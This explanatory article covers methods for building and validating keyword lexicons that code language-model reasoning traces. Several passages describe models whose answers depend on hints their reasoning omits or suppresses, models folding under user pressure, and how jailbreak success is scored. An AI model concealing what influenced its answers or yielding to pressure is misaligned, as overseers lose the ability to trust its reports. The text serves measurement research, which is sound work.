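# Keyword lexicons for coding the reasoning of language models: building them, checking them and judging what they support

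## What a keyword lexicon does when it scores a model's reasoning

A keyword lexicon is a fixed list of words and phrases, with matching rules, used to sort texts into categories. Content analysts have long applied such lexicons to newspaper articles and survey answers. Researchers now also apply them to the text a language model writes while working out an answer. They search that text for the listed phrases and report how often it contains refusals, hesitation, or acknowledgments that something in the prompt influenced the model.

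Many current models write out intermediate steps before or alongside their answer. This text is the reasoning trace, which many papers call a chain of thought. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) measured median trace lengths of 827 to 3,818 tokens (words or pieces of words) across twelve models. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) define externalized reasoning as reasoning whose intermediate steps are observable, so that an observer can inspect, check or reuse them. They want evaluators to study those steps because the final answer alone gives little indication of how the model reached it. However, a trace may omit whatever influenced the model's answer, and no method of coding the text can recover what it omits.

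### From text to match, code and rate

Each entry in a lexicon, called an expression, is a word, a phrase or a regular expression, which is a pattern that matches a set of strings. For example, one of Young's regular expressions matches "professor" followed by "said", "believes", "thinks" or "suggests". The category that a match assigns is called the code.

The software first searches the text for each expression, and a match can fail for reasons a human reader would not notice. The refusal search in *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) included "I can't" with a straight apostrophe, so it missed responses with a curly apostrophe until the researchers converted all apostrophes to one form.

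A rule then turns matches into a code, and often a single match is enough. Young wrote 38 patterns for six types of hint and coded a trace as "faithful", meaning that it acknowledged the hint, if any pattern for the relevant type matched. A longer text has more chances to match, which can skew comparisons between texts of different lengths. With simple keyword lists, Young found acknowledgment in about 87.5% of reasoning traces and about 28.6% of final answers, and took the gap as a sign that models suppress in their answers what they recognise in their reasoning. Some of the gap may come from length alone. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), which makes the same kind of comparison, concedes that longer traces give keywords more chances to appear.

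The last step is to compute a rate, and its meaning depends on the denominator. Young put each question to a model with and without a hint, and computed the rate only over the runs in which the model changed its answer to the hinted one. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, divided by all trials under a given prompt, whether or not the model followed the hint, which gave 394 acknowledgments in 1,908 trials, or 20.7%. Both figures are called acknowledgment, but a trial in which the model ignores the hint and never mentions it lowers Mehta's rate and doesn't affect Young's.

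### Why researchers use lexicons

The obvious attraction of a keyword lexicon is its low cost. A companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), describes pattern matching as free and instantaneous. The alternative in that paper was an LLM judge, a language model instructed to read the text and assign the code, which cost $48.99 for 10,276 traces, or about half a cent per trace. The saving hardly matters for a dataset of this size, but it starts to matter when someone wants to code millions of texts or recode the same texts after every change to a definition.

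Repeatability is probably the better reason. The same lexicon always gives the same codes on the same text, on anyone's computer, whereas a commercial judge model may change or disappear. Readers can also inspect a lexicon's rules without running anything. For example, one of Young's published patterns, in the list for hints that claim unauthorized access to the answer key, matches phrases such as "should not use this information". A model that writes those words is rejecting the hint, but the pattern still counts the trace as faithful.

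Researchers have used lexicons to detect several behaviors in language models. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) counts a response as a refusal if it contains phrases such as "I can't help" or "I'm unable to". *Decoupled Physical Modeling and Execution for Physics Reasoning* (2026) counts self-reflection, or stopping to reconsider, through phrases such as "wait", "hold on" and "let me check". *Why Models Know But Don't Say* treats any use of "professor", "expert" or "authority" as an admission that the model noticed an expert's suggested answer.

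### One phrase in three traces

Suppose a prompt contains a multiple-choice question about the age of a ruin and a hint that a professor thinks the answer is B. A researcher wants to know how often the model relies on the professor's opinion. The code is "the trace endorses the hint", and the lexicon has one expression, "go with the professor". Here are three invented traces.

| Trace | Treatment of the hint | Bare pattern | Correct code |
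| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "The dates point to A, but a professor would know better. I'll go with the professor: B." | adopts it | match | endorses |
| "I won't go with the professor. The dates rule out B, so the answer is A." | rejects it | match | does not endorse |
| "The prompt may be checking whether I go with the professor. The dates point to B." | reports it | match | does not endorse |

The bare pattern's four words appear in every row, so it gives an endorsement rate of 100%, when the true rate is one in three.

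It also misses endorsements phrased differently. This example draws on a real experiment in Chua and Evans (2025), *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, which used the cue that a Stanford professor thinks a given answer is right. In one trace, a Qwen model cites the professor's choice of D and concludes, "I should probably go with D as well". The phrase "go with the professor" does not match this plain endorsement.

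### Mention, endorsement and dependence

All three invented traces mention the hint by naming the professor's opinion. Only the trace that ends "I'll go with the professor: B" endorses the hint, meaning that it adopts the opinion as a reason. Dependence concerns the model's answer rather than the trace's wording. In practice, the answer depends on the hint if the model would have answered differently without it.

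Researchers test whether a cue changed a model's answer by asking the question with and without the cue, because no phrase in the trace can settle this. Chua and Evans study only the cases where the model switches, such as from A on the plain question to B when the prompt says a professor favours B. A single switch is not quite proof that the cue caused it, because their models also changed answers about 1% to 5% of the time through randomness or sensitivity to wording. Reasoning models given a cue switched roughly 10% to 30% of the time.

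Mention, endorsement and dependence do not always occur together. A model that would have chosen B anyway may still write "I'll go with the professor", which is endorsement without dependence. Chua and Evans give an example of the opposite, in which the answer depends on a cue that the trace never mentions. Asked which culture earlier writers knew as the temple-mound builders, a model argues for the Hohokam on the merits and leaves out the professor, although it correctly answers Mississippian without the cue.

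Published studies do not always make these distinctions. Young discusses a common pattern in which the model notes that the professor suggested B, analyses the chemistry, and reports that it also arrives at B. The pattern matcher counts this as acknowledging the hint. The LLM judge does not, because the trace presents the analysis as independent. Young considers both readings defensible because the matcher measures mention and the judge measures dependence. But the judge also has only the text to work from. Every trace in that dataset came from a run in which the model had switched to the hinted answer, so a "no" from the judge means only that the trace does not present the hint as a reason, not that the hint had no effect. A reading of the text can establish little more than endorsement, so the running example uses endorsement as the code.

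### Precision, recall, specificity and kappa

Researchers check how well a lexicon assigns its code by comparing its output with reference labels, the codes that human readers assign without seeing that output. Suppose, with invented numbers, that readers and a lexicon somewhat better than the bare pattern each code the same 100 traces from the professor experiment.

| | Readers: endorses | Readers: does not endorse | Total |
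| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lexicon flags | 32 | 18 | 50 |
| Lexicon does not flag | 8 | 42 | 50 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Precision is the share of flagged traces that are true endorsements (32 of 50, or 0.64). Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of true endorsements that the lexicon flags (32 of 40, or 0.80). Specificity is the share of traces without a true endorsement that the lexicon does not flag (42 of 60, or 0.70).

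The lexicon and the readers agree on 32 + 42 = 74 traces. Some of that agreement would arise even if the lexicon flagged traces at random, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, 0.74, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. The lexicon flags 50% of traces and the readers code 40% as endorsements, so by chance they would agree on "endorses" in 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20 of traces and on "does not endorse" in 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.30. That makes p_e = 0.50 and κ = 0.24 / 0.50 = 0.48. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

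When the code is rarer, these measures change by different amounts. Suppose another model endorses the hint in only 10 of 100 traces, while the lexicon's recall and specificity stay the same. The lexicon now flags 8 of the 10 endorsements and 27 of the 90 other traces. Precision falls from 0.64 to 8/35, or about 0.23. Raw agreement falls only from 74% to 71%, but kappa drops by half, to about 0.24. A paper using these counts would report an endorsement rate of 35% when the true rate is 10%. To interpret a reported precision or kappa, readers therefore need to know how common the code was in the texts used to calculate it.

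Chua and Evans use "recall" to mean the share of switched answers in which the model describes the cue's influence. It is a score for the model and doesn't measure how often their LLM judge read a trace correctly.

Phrase matching has been tested against human labels for refusals. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that it agreed with human consensus on 90.0% of responses (κ = 0.80), compared with 96.3% (κ = 0.93) for a trained classifier. These figures cover only responses where the human readers agreed with one another, which were presumably the easier ones. The patterns in *Defensive Refusal Bias* reached 80.0% (κ = 0.60). Models tend to refuse in stock phrases, so without testing there is little reason to expect a lexicon for endorsement to do as well. Neither Young nor Mehta had human labels to test against.

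### Whether the score measures what its name says

A measure has construct validity when it captures the thing it is named after. A bathroom scale could return the same number every morning and still not be a valid measure of fitness. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on benchmarks for language models, says that a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading when construct validity is low. The same is true of a lexicon's rate. In the professor example, "Endorsement, 100%" was an accurate count of a four-word string, but it did not measure endorsement.

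In Mehta's study, a lexicon may not measure what its name says. One prompt told models to check each question for hints and, if they noticed any, to state what they observed. In a control experiment, Mehta gave this instruction with 220 questions that contained no hint, and the lexicon still coded 150 responses (68.2%) as acknowledging one. Mehta concludes that the instruction makes models report hints that are not there. But the lexicon's expressions include "hint", "notice", "observe" and "metadata", which largely repeat the words of the instruction. A response such as "I notice no hints here" follows the instruction and matches two of them. Mehta acknowledges that nobody validated the matches by hand or computed precision or recall, so the published figures do not show how many of the 150 responses invented a hint and how many denied one. If most were denials, the 68.2% mostly measures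 the lexicon's errors rather than the models'. The 100% acknowledgment rate in the main experiment is uncertain for the same reason, since the models received the same instruction, though the hints there were real.

Three faults in particular can make a lexicon's score measure something other than what the lexicon is named for. The first is circularity, where a researcher chooses or adjusts the expressions on the same traces that then supply or test the result, so the lexicon looks better than it would on traces nobody had read. The second is mishandled negation, which counts "I won't go with the professor" as an endorsement or, where a rule against negation is too broad, excludes a genuine one such as "I'm not sure about the dates, so I'll go with the professor". The third is the use of unvalidated expressions, whose matches nobody has checked against human reading in the kind of text being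 scored. Such an expression can fill a code with unrelated passages even though the reported rate looks ordinary.

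## Defining the code and choosing the expressions

To build a lexicon, a researcher defines the code, fixes the unit of text that receives it, collects candidate expressions, sets the matching rules and decides how to turn matches into a number. The definition comes before the expressions, even though a few phrases come to mind at once, because without it the code comes to mean "contains these phrases" and nobody has grounds for calling a match wrong.

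### Writing the definition

For the professor experiment, a workable definition might be "The trace endorses the hint if it offers the professor's opinion as a reason for its answer." One sentence like this is enough to settle the clear cases. The researcher then adds examples that meet the definition and examples that don't, most of them borderline, because two readers would disagree about those. These examples are invented.

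| Passage | Code | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "The professor's view tips it from A to B." | endorses | the opinion is one reason among several |
| "The dates give B, which is also what the professor said." | does not endorse | the answer rests on the dates |
| "If the professor is right, the answer is B." | does not endorse | the trace only considers the opinion |
| "I'll go with the professor. Actually, the dates rule out B. A." | does not endorse | the trace withdraws the reason before answering |

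Young's pattern matcher and LLM judge disagreed on passages like the second one. Another researcher could reasonably code it the other way, as long as they write down the choice before scoring begins.

Two measures can share a name but follow different definitions. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, measured how often language models complied with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to draw out content that a model's developers trained it to refuse. Their keyword search counted an attack as successful if the reply was at least ten characters long and contained none of 30 refusal phrases. Their LLM judge assessed whether the reply gave substantive help with the harmful request. A long enough off-topic reply with none of these phrases would therefore count as a success under the keyword rule but a failure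 under the judge's. Helm and colleagues counted empty replies and blocks by the model's provider as refusals.

### Fixing the unit

The unit is the stretch of text that receives a code, which can be a sentence, a step in the reasoning or the whole trace. Suppose ten traces have 50 sentences each. Three traces each contain one sentence endorsing the hint, one contains seven, and the other six contain none. The endorsement rate is 40% if the unit is the trace (four of ten) but 2% if the unit is the sentence (ten of 500). Both figures are correct, but a paper that reports "2% endorsement" without naming the unit will mislead most of its readers.

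Small units also split some endorsements. In "The professor says B. I'll go with that", neither sentence is a clear endorsement by itself. Large units are harder to code when a trace changes direction, as in the table's last passage. A reader coding steps would mark an endorsement and then a withdrawal, but a reader coding the whole trace has to know which one counts.

Refusal studies have this problem when they examine only the start of a reply. Zhao, Dou and Huang (2024), in *EEG-Defender*, generated 64 tokens per reply for most of their jailbreaks and searched those for refusal phrases. They generated 128 tokens for two types of attack. Those attacks bury the harmful question among harmless tasks, such as writing a platitude or a cookie recipe, so a refusal may come late. Any reply that refuses only after the cut-off is counted as a successful attack.

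In an example from *REFLECTOR* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model receives a disguised request for a cyberattack plan. It replies "Absolutely! Let me help you!" and gives a first step, then calls the plan unethical and refuses to go on. A search of the opening words would code this reply as compliance, and a search of the whole reply would code it as a refusal, but the reply contains a little of both. Ma and colleagues considered matching on opening phrases too brittle for judging safety and used two models to judge harm instead.

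The professor experiment measures how often a model's reasoning endorses the hint, so the natural unit to code is the whole trace. The search can still run sentence by sentence, so that a pattern doesn't match "professor" in one paragraph and "is right" in another. A written rule can then combine the sentence results into one code per trace.

### Four sources of expressions

A researcher starting from theory works from the definition and lists the ways English expresses deference, such as "defer to", "trust", "rely on" and "take his word for it". This covers the concept fairly evenly, including forms that no available trace contains, but it tends to miss how models write. For example, the Qwen trace from Chua and Evans uses "go with", which a researcher working from a theory of deference would be unlikely to list.

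Borrowing a published list saves work and makes results easier to compare with earlier ones, but words change meaning between kinds of text. *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?* (Loughran and McDonald, 2011) tested the negative words of a general-purpose Harvard dictionary on the annual reports that American companies filed between 1994 and 2008. Words that are not usually negative in finance, such as "tax", "cost", "capital" and "liability", made up 73.8% of the negative word count. The dictionary also lacked words that are negative in company reports, such as "litigation" and "misstatement". A borrowed list of hedging words could fail in the same way on reasoning traces, for example by counting "possible" as doubt when a probability problem has "six possible outcomes".

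Brainstorming depends on what one person happens to recall. King, Lam and Roberts (2017), in *Computer-Assisted Keyword and Document Set Discovery from Unstructured Text*, asked 43 people, mostly political science undergraduates, for keywords that would pick out posts about Obamacare from a set of Twitter posts about healthcare. Of the 149 different keywords they produced, 66% appeared on only one list each, and no two lists were the same. Some of the words that appeared only once were probably poor choices, so the figure measures how much lists vary rather than how many good words each person missed. Even so, two colleagues who each wrote a lexicon from memory would probably produce quite different ones. King, Lam and Roberts argue that people recognise good keywords far better than they recall them, and they built software that proposes candidates for a person to accept or reject.

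Reading outputs turns up phrases that theory and memory don't supply, but it can miss many that don't appear in the sample. If a phrase occurs in 1% of traces, someone who reads 50 of them has a 61% chance of missing it (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61) and would need to read about 300 to reduce that chance to 5%. Phrases found in one model's outputs may also be rare in another's. Scoring the same traces with the resulting lexicon is circular, because its phrases were chosen from them.

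These weaknesses differ enough that it makes sense to combine the sources. Theory can supply the kinds of endorsement to look for, and reading can supply the wording for each kind. Recording the source of every expression helps later readers tell which ones came from a different kind of text.

### Refusal lists, borrowed and edited

Many refusal lists are based on the one Zou and colleagues (2023) used in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Their jailbreak method searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply when an attacker adds it to a harmful request. They counted an attack as successful if the reply contained none of the stock refusals on their list, and later researchers adopted this simple test.

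Zhao and colleagues extended that list in 2024 to test defences for the chat models Llama 2 and Vicuna. They also removed "As an", "As an AI" and "As an Assistant". Those phrases often appeared in helpful answers to harmless questions when the models ran a rival defence called SafeDecoding, and the list counted those answers as refusals. The edited list still contains "It is not", "I do not" and "illegal", so it matches an answer that begins "It is not hard to bake bread".

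Another 2024 paper, *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (Wang, Hu and colleagues), keeps "As an AI" in its list of 13 phrases for studying false refusal, in which a model turns down a safe request such as "how do I kill a Python process?" Whether the phrase belongs on a list depends on how the models being scored use it. If a model answers 100 safe requests helpfully but opens 12 of the answers with "As an AI", a list that includes the phrase gives a false refusal rate of 12% when the true rate is zero.

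A researcher could also build a list from the most frequent words in the target model's own refusals. With Llama 2 this might yield "helpful" and "respectful", because the model's default system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before the user's message, instructs it to be a "helpful, respectful and honest assistant". These words may well be common in its refusals, but they also appear in answers that offer "a helpful recipe" or explain how to write a respectful letter.

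Some groups checked their lists against the judgments of human readers. Cao, Yang and Zhao (2024), in *SCANS*, hired three people to judge replies from Llama 2 and Vicuna on two test sets, XSTest and OKTest, made up largely of safe questions that contain alarming words. String matching gave refusal rates close to the readers'. Similar rates do not guarantee agreement on each reply, since a missed refusal and a false match cancel out in the rate. Matching seems to have worked because the models used the listed phrases when they refused. Asked how to "kill the lights" in a room, for example, Llama 2 began "I apologize, but I cannot provide instructions", which contains two of them.

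Wang and colleagues found that their list caught most refusals of safe requests that merely sound harmful. On harmful requests, they found what they call a minor gap between the list and human readers, but they didn't give its size. They therefore used a trained classifier for their main safety results and kept string matching for following trends. Both checks cover models from 2023 and 2024, so they can't show how well the same phrases fit the refusals of current systems.

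The 2026 study by Helm and colleagues shows how far a keyword list and an LLM judge can diverge, though it has no human labels. They applied both to 38,947 replies from 79 models. The average attack success rate was 51.3% by keywords and 22.6% by the judge. The average gap per model, ignoring its direction, was 28.8 points, almost the same as the gap between the averages, so the keyword rate must have been higher for nearly every model. The two methods still ranked the models similarly (a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 means identical order).

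Helm and colleagues conclude that their findings based on rankings hold under either judge. That seems fair, but the effect sizes are less reliable. They tested whether a defence helps a model more when it was tuned on a similarly behaving model than when it was tuned on one from the same company. The advantage was 4.1 percentage points by keywords, the only figure given in the abstract, and 0.9 by the judge.

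The two scores were much closer on harmless requests. Across 100 such prompts, the models used to develop the defences complied 73% of the time according to the keywords and 68% according to the judge. Wang and colleagues also found better agreement on safe requests than on harmful ones. One possible reason is that harmful requests draw more evasive or useless replies, which contain no stock refusal but give no help either. If so, much of the gap exists because the two methods define success differently, and adding phrases to the list would not close it.

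### Setting the matching rules

Before searching for a chosen expression, the researcher has to decide where a match may begin and end, which spelling differences to ignore, and what to do when matches overlap.

Without word boundaries, software finds expressions inside other words. For example, a search for the discarded phrase "As an" that ignores capital letters matches "the temple has an altar". Regular expressions have a symbol that requires a word to start or end at a given point, which removes such matches. Boundaries don't help with inflection, though. "Go with the professor" still misses "going with the professor" and "went with the professor", so the lexicon needs those forms too.

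Capital letters can also help distinguish between uses of a word. A case-sensitive search for "Sorry" mostly finds apologies at the start of a sentence, while a search that ignores case also finds phrases like "the ruin is in a sorry state".

Small differences in characters cause misses, as the curly apostrophe in "I can't" did in *Refusal Is Not Scored*. Cao and colleagues list both "I cannot" and "I can not" for a similar reason. A plain search will also miss "go with the professor" if there is a line break before "the professor" or if asterisks put "professor" in bold. The usual remedy is to convert every text to one form before searching, with one kind of apostrophe, single spaces and no formatting marks.

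Loose patterns instead match sentences with the wrong meaning. A pattern that allows any words between "trust" and "professor" matches "I trust what the professor says", but also "I trust the dates more than the professor". Limiting the gap to three or four words removes some of these false matches, but not all.

Some matches come from the prompt rather than from the model's reasoning. Models often restate a question before working on it, so a trace may contain "a professor thinks the answer is B" because the prompt did. Llama 2's default system prompt contains "unethical" and "illegal", both on the list that Zhao and colleagues used, so a reply that repeats the system prompt would match whether or not the model refuses. Researchers can run the lexicon on the prompts alone to find which expressions need attention. They can also delete copied passages from the traces before scoring, although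 paraphrases will remain.

Overlapping expressions can inflate match counts. The list in *EEG-Defender* contains both "I cannot" and "I cannot support", so one refusal can match twice. A longest-match search avoids this by taking the longest expression that fits at each point and continuing after it. Requiring a minimum gap goes further by ignoring any match that begins within, say, five tokens of the last one.

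Suppose a lexicon contains "go with", "go with the professor" and "trust the professor", and a trace contains "I'll go with the professor, so trust the professor". A naive search counts three matches. The longest-match rule drops "go with" and leaves two. Only a comma and "so" separate these, so requiring a gap of five tokens between matches leaves one, which is right if the sentence expresses a single decision. The gap rule would be useful in early stopping, where software ends a model's reasoning once it detects enough signs that the model is finished, because one repeated thought should not count as several signs. However, the rule also merges two separate decisions made in quick succession. Models also divide text into tokens differently, so a five-token gap is not always the same amount of text.

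### Presence, count or rate

The researcher can record whether a trace contains any match, how many it contains, or how many it contains per thousand words. Suppose one trace has two matches in 500 words and another has eight in 4,000. Both contain a match, and the longer trace has more, but the shorter one has a higher rate, with four matches per thousand words against two.

Presence suits a code that describes a single decision, such as endorsing the hint, because a model that endorses the professor three times has not relied on him three times as much. But the risk of a false match grows with the length of the trace. If a lexicon wrongly matches one sentence in 200 and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 18% in a trace of 40 sentences and 63% in a trace of 200.

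A rate suits behavior that can recur throughout a trace, such as hesitation. It corrects for length, but it assumes that longer traces contain proportionally more opportunities for the behavior. That assumption fails for a one-off decision. A single endorsement scores 2 per thousand words in a 500-word trace but 0.25 in a 4,000-word trace. A raw count makes sense mainly when the traces are of similar length or when the total itself matters.

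Researchers must also choose whether to average the traces' rates or pool their text. In the example above, the two rates average 3 matches per thousand words, while pooling the text gives ten matches in 4,500 words, or about 2.2 per thousand. The mean weights each trace equally, while the pooled rate gives longer traces more weight, so the choice can affect a comparison between a terse model and a wordy one.

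## Keeping the discovery of expressions apart from scoring

Reading a model's traces is a good way to learn how it words an endorsement, but scoring the same traces with a lexicon built from them is circular. Neuroscientists call this double dipping, because researchers use the same data to choose what to analyse and then to analyse it.

In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) show how large the distortion can be. They analysed brain scans of people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. They used all the scans to pick out the points in one brain region whose activity differed between conditions. They then divided the scans in half, trained a simple classifier on one half and tested it on the other. The classifier distinguished both the two tasks and the kinds of object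 with more than 90% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. It did just as well when they replaced the scans with random numbers.

The researchers had already used data from both halves to choose the points, so the split came too late. When they chose the points independently of the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, which showed that this finding was an artefact. Accuracy for the kind of object fell to about 75% but stayed statistically significant, so that finding was real but had been exaggerated.

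Kriegeskorte and colleagues found at least one analysis of this type in 57 of the 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They did not conclude that those papers were wrong, since a paper's main claim may not rest on the affected analysis and the distortion may be small.

A lexicon study selects phrases much as a brain-imaging study selects points in the brain. It can become circular when the researcher reports accuracy on the same texts used to tune the lexicon, picks expressions because they differ between the groups being compared, includes words from the prompt or the outcome, or treats one model's phrasing as the standard for every model.

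### Reporting accuracy on the texts used for tuning

Suppose human readers have labelled 100 traces from the professor experiment and found 40 endorsements. A first lexicon catches 28 of them. The researcher reads the 12 misses and adds a phrase from each, such as "who am I to argue with Stanford", which raises recall on these traces from 0.70 to 1.00. But a phrase copied from one trace may never turn up in another. On 100 new traces, again with 40 endorsements, the original lexicon catches 28 and the enlarged one catches 32, so recall rises from 0.70 to only 0.80. Reporting 1.00 would make the gain look three times as large as it is.

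Precision can rise in the same artificial way if the researcher writes an exclusion rule for each false match. A scoring rule with enough adjustable parts can fit any set of cases. Kriegeskorte and colleagues point out that a linear classifier with 100 measurements per case can separate 100 cases perfectly even when the two groups come from the same distribution. A lexicon that gives each of 100 phrases its own weight is about as flexible.

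An overfitted lexicon loses accuracy on new texts. Readers of a paper usually have no new texts to try, but they can check whether the authors built and tested the lexicon on the same labelled set. Other warning signs are near-perfect scores for a code that human readers find difficult, and expressions so specific that each could hardly match more than one trace.

### Picking expressions because they differ between groups

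Suppose a researcher has 200 traces from each of two prompts and wants to know whether the first prompt produces more deference. They list 500 phrases from the traces, keep the ten most associated with the first prompt, and call them markers of deference. Then they count those ten phrases in the same 400 traces.

Assume that the prompts make no difference at all. Each phrase occurs in 10% of traces under either prompt, independently of the others. The standard error of the difference between the two observed rates, which measures how far chance alone tends to push them apart, is

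√(0.10 × 0.90 / 200 + 0.10 × 0.90 / 200) = 0.03

or 3 percentage points. For any one phrase, a difference of more than 6 points would be unusual. Among 500 phrases, however, the largest difference in favour of the first prompt will be about three standard errors, or 9 points. The ten that most favour that prompt will average about 7.2 points each, so they will appear in roughly 13.6% of its traces and 6.4% of the other prompt's.

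Adding up the ten phrases makes the illusion much stronger. The differences all have the same sign, so they add up to about 72 points, or 0.72 extra matches per trace, while the standard error grows only with the square root of the number of phrases, to 3 × √10 ≈ 9.5 points.

| | Traces used to choose the phrases | Fresh traces (expected) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matches per trace, first prompt | 1.36 | 1.00 |
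| Matches per trace, second prompt | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Difference | 0.72 | 0 |
| Standard error | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| z (difference divided by standard error) | 7.6 | 0 |

Someone who didn't know how the researcher chose the phrases would expect a z of 7.6 by chance less than once in a trillion studies, but this procedure ordinarily produces one that large when there is no real difference to find. Real phrases are not independent, and some are more common than others. This would change the size of the spurious difference, but the expected difference on fresh traces would still be zero.

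The usual correction for running many tests does not solve this problem. With 500 phrases, a strict correction requires a single phrase to differ by nearly 12 points, so the largest chance difference, about 9 points, would correctly fail. But the ten-phrase total passes easily, because the researcher has in effect searched more than 10²⁰ possible sets of ten phrases.

Choosing expressions and scoring them on the same data can bias a comparison even when the expressions reflect a real effect. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that was equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in C and D. They located the region by comparing A with D, using a strict statistical threshold, and then compared A with B on the same data. The difference between A and B was significant at the 5% level in 20 of 100 simulations, where about five would be expected. In a lexicon study, A might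 be a prompt with a confident hint, B one with a tentative hint and D one with no hint. Phrases chosen because they separate confident hints from no hint will tend to score higher for confident hints than for tentative ones on the same data, even if the model endorses both equally often.

This is hard to notice by looking at the list, because a person can find a reason for almost any phrase. "Given that" might suggest accepting a premise, and "as stated" might suggest trusting the source. In *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts*, Egami, Fong and colleagues (2018) warn that people can easily justify a way of coding texts after the fact, even when the pattern behind it is random. They conclude that checking the codes against the texts may not be enough protection.

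A better check is to shuffle the prompt labels among the 400 traces, then choose ten phrases again and count them. In this example the shuffled data would also give a z of about 7.6, so the original result is no stronger than chance would produce. Each shuffle has to include choosing the phrases again, because recounting only the original ten would make their z look extraordinary. A program can repeat the choice hundreds of times, but a researcher who picked the phrases by reading needs fresh traces instead.

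### Including words from the prompt or the outcome

If a lexicon contains words from the prompt, as Mehta's contained "hint" and "notice", the rate of matches can differ between prompts even if the model reasons the same way under both. This problem shows up when the rate changes after the researcher rewords the prompt without changing its meaning.

Words that state the outcome cause a similar problem. Suppose the lexicon for endorsing the professor includes "so the answer is B", where B is the professor's choice. Endorsement will then strongly predict answering B, because many traces that end in B contain those words regardless of what led to the answer. A researcher who finds an association this strong should delete the shared expressions and check how much of the association remains.

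The overlap can be less obvious when a person applies the code. In *From Output to Process* (KICSS 2025), Morozumi and Hayashi asked 23 models, three times each, to list 25 things that might go wrong with an AI system for matching people. The hit rate, which is the share of listed risks that matched incidents recorded during the real project, ranged from 9.3% to 58.2%. They attribute the gap to reasoning patterns. In their account, the strongest pattern is to break the system into parts before looking for risks, while weaker ones are to fill in a checklist of risk types or start by brainstorming.

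Morozumi and Hayashi acknowledge that inferring the patterns from the same outputs that determine the hit rate risks circular reasoning. To address this, an expert first derived the patterns from the reasoning logs of eight models and noted what the outputs of each looked like. The expert then used those notes to classify the other 15 models from their outputs alone.

Starting from the logs helps because they are separate from the lists that are scored. But the notes on outputs include the outcome itself. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the models that break the system into parts, the noted characteristics include "High Hit Rate", which the pattern is supposed to explain. The top-scoring model, Llama 4 Maverick Turbo, had no logs. The expert put it in the same group because it identified a bug in the matching algorithm. That bug was a real incident, so identifying it also counted as a hit.

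The classification doesn't simply follow the scores, since Llama 4 Maverick is in the strongest group with a hit rate of 33.3% and Claude Sonnet 4 is in the checklist group with 48.0%. But a single expert judged both the hits and the patterns. Three months later, the same expert re-rated the hits in 173 scenarios and agreed almost perfectly with the original ratings, but did not re-rate the patterns.

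The comparison is cleaner among the eight models with logs. The three that take the system apart have an average hit rate of 48.4%, the four that use a checklist average 37.0%, and the one that brainstorms scores 30.7%. This fits the paper's explanation, but the top three are all Google Gemini models, so their higher hit rate might come from their reasoning pattern or from Gemini models being good at this task for other reasons.

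### Making one model's phrasing the standard

Suppose two models each endorse the professor in 60 of 200 traces, a rate of 30%. A researcher builds the lexicon by reading traces from the first model, which often writes "I'll go with the professor". The second model more often writes "I defer to the expert here". The lexicon catches 54 of the first model's endorsements but only 30 of the second's. If there are no false matches, the reported rates are 27% and 15%, and the researcher concludes that the first model is almost twice as deferential. A lexicon built from the second model's traces could reverse the ranking.

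That reversal is the clearest symptom, but a simpler warning sign is that the model whose traces supplied the expressions also has the highest rate. That ranking may be correct, so the researcher has to read unflagged traces from the other models to check. Lists of reflection words taken from one model family have the same weakness when researchers apply them to other families.

In the published version of *How to make causal inferences using texts*, Egami, Fong and colleagues (2022) explain why some of this is unavoidable. They distinguish a concept, which can apply to different collections of text, from the rules for detecting it, which may not. They suggest that a researcher studying right-wing populism might look for affection for Donald Trump in American editorials, but pay more attention to distaste for the European Union in British ones. A score of 0.9 would then mean something different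 in each country. They recommend asking whether an effect has the same direction in both places rather than the same size.

For language models, this suggests that a separate lexicon for each model can be better than a common one, provided that human readers check each lexicon on its own model's traces. The models' rates are then easier to defend as measures of the same code, though small differences between them may still come from the lexicons.

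### Reading outputs improves the code

A researcher can avoid tuning and selection by writing the whole lexicon before looking at any traces. But Egami and colleagues object in their 2018 version that a coding scheme written without seeing any texts will miss important concepts and measure the others less well. For example, someone who has never read a reasoning trace may not realise how often a model tentatively states an opinion and then rejects it.

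Some evidence comes from *Conduct Under Pressure* (Parikh, 2026), which studies how 60 models respond when a user keeps pushing, for example by insisting that 5 × 9 is 54. Its main code records whether the model held its position or gave in. Seventeen further codes describe how the model did so, for example by naming the user's feelings or warning of consequences.

Parikh read 40 transcripts and drafted a codebook. Six LLM coders applied the draft to every transcript, and Parikh revised it once in light of the disagreements before freezing it. Parikh tried another revision but did not adopt it, because it increased agreement among the LLM coders without increasing their agreement with any of the human coders.

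On 198 transcripts that had supplied no examples for the codebook, the LLM coders' held-or-folded labels agreed with Parikh's at a kappa of 0.84 to 0.91. The same coders reached 0.68 to 0.81 on these transcripts when they used rules written before the codebook existed, so Parikh credits the codebook for the improvement.

Both ranges measure agreement with Parikh, who wrote the codebook. A codebook naturally conveys its author's distinctions better than earlier rules do. Under one of Parikh's rules, a conversation counts as folded if the model abandons its position in any reply, even if it recovers later. Coders without this rule could disagree with Parikh about those conversations without misreading them. The gap is therefore good evidence that reading helped Parikh state the code, but weaker evidence that the resulting code measures folding better. Labels from someone who helped write neither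 set of rules would provide a stronger test.

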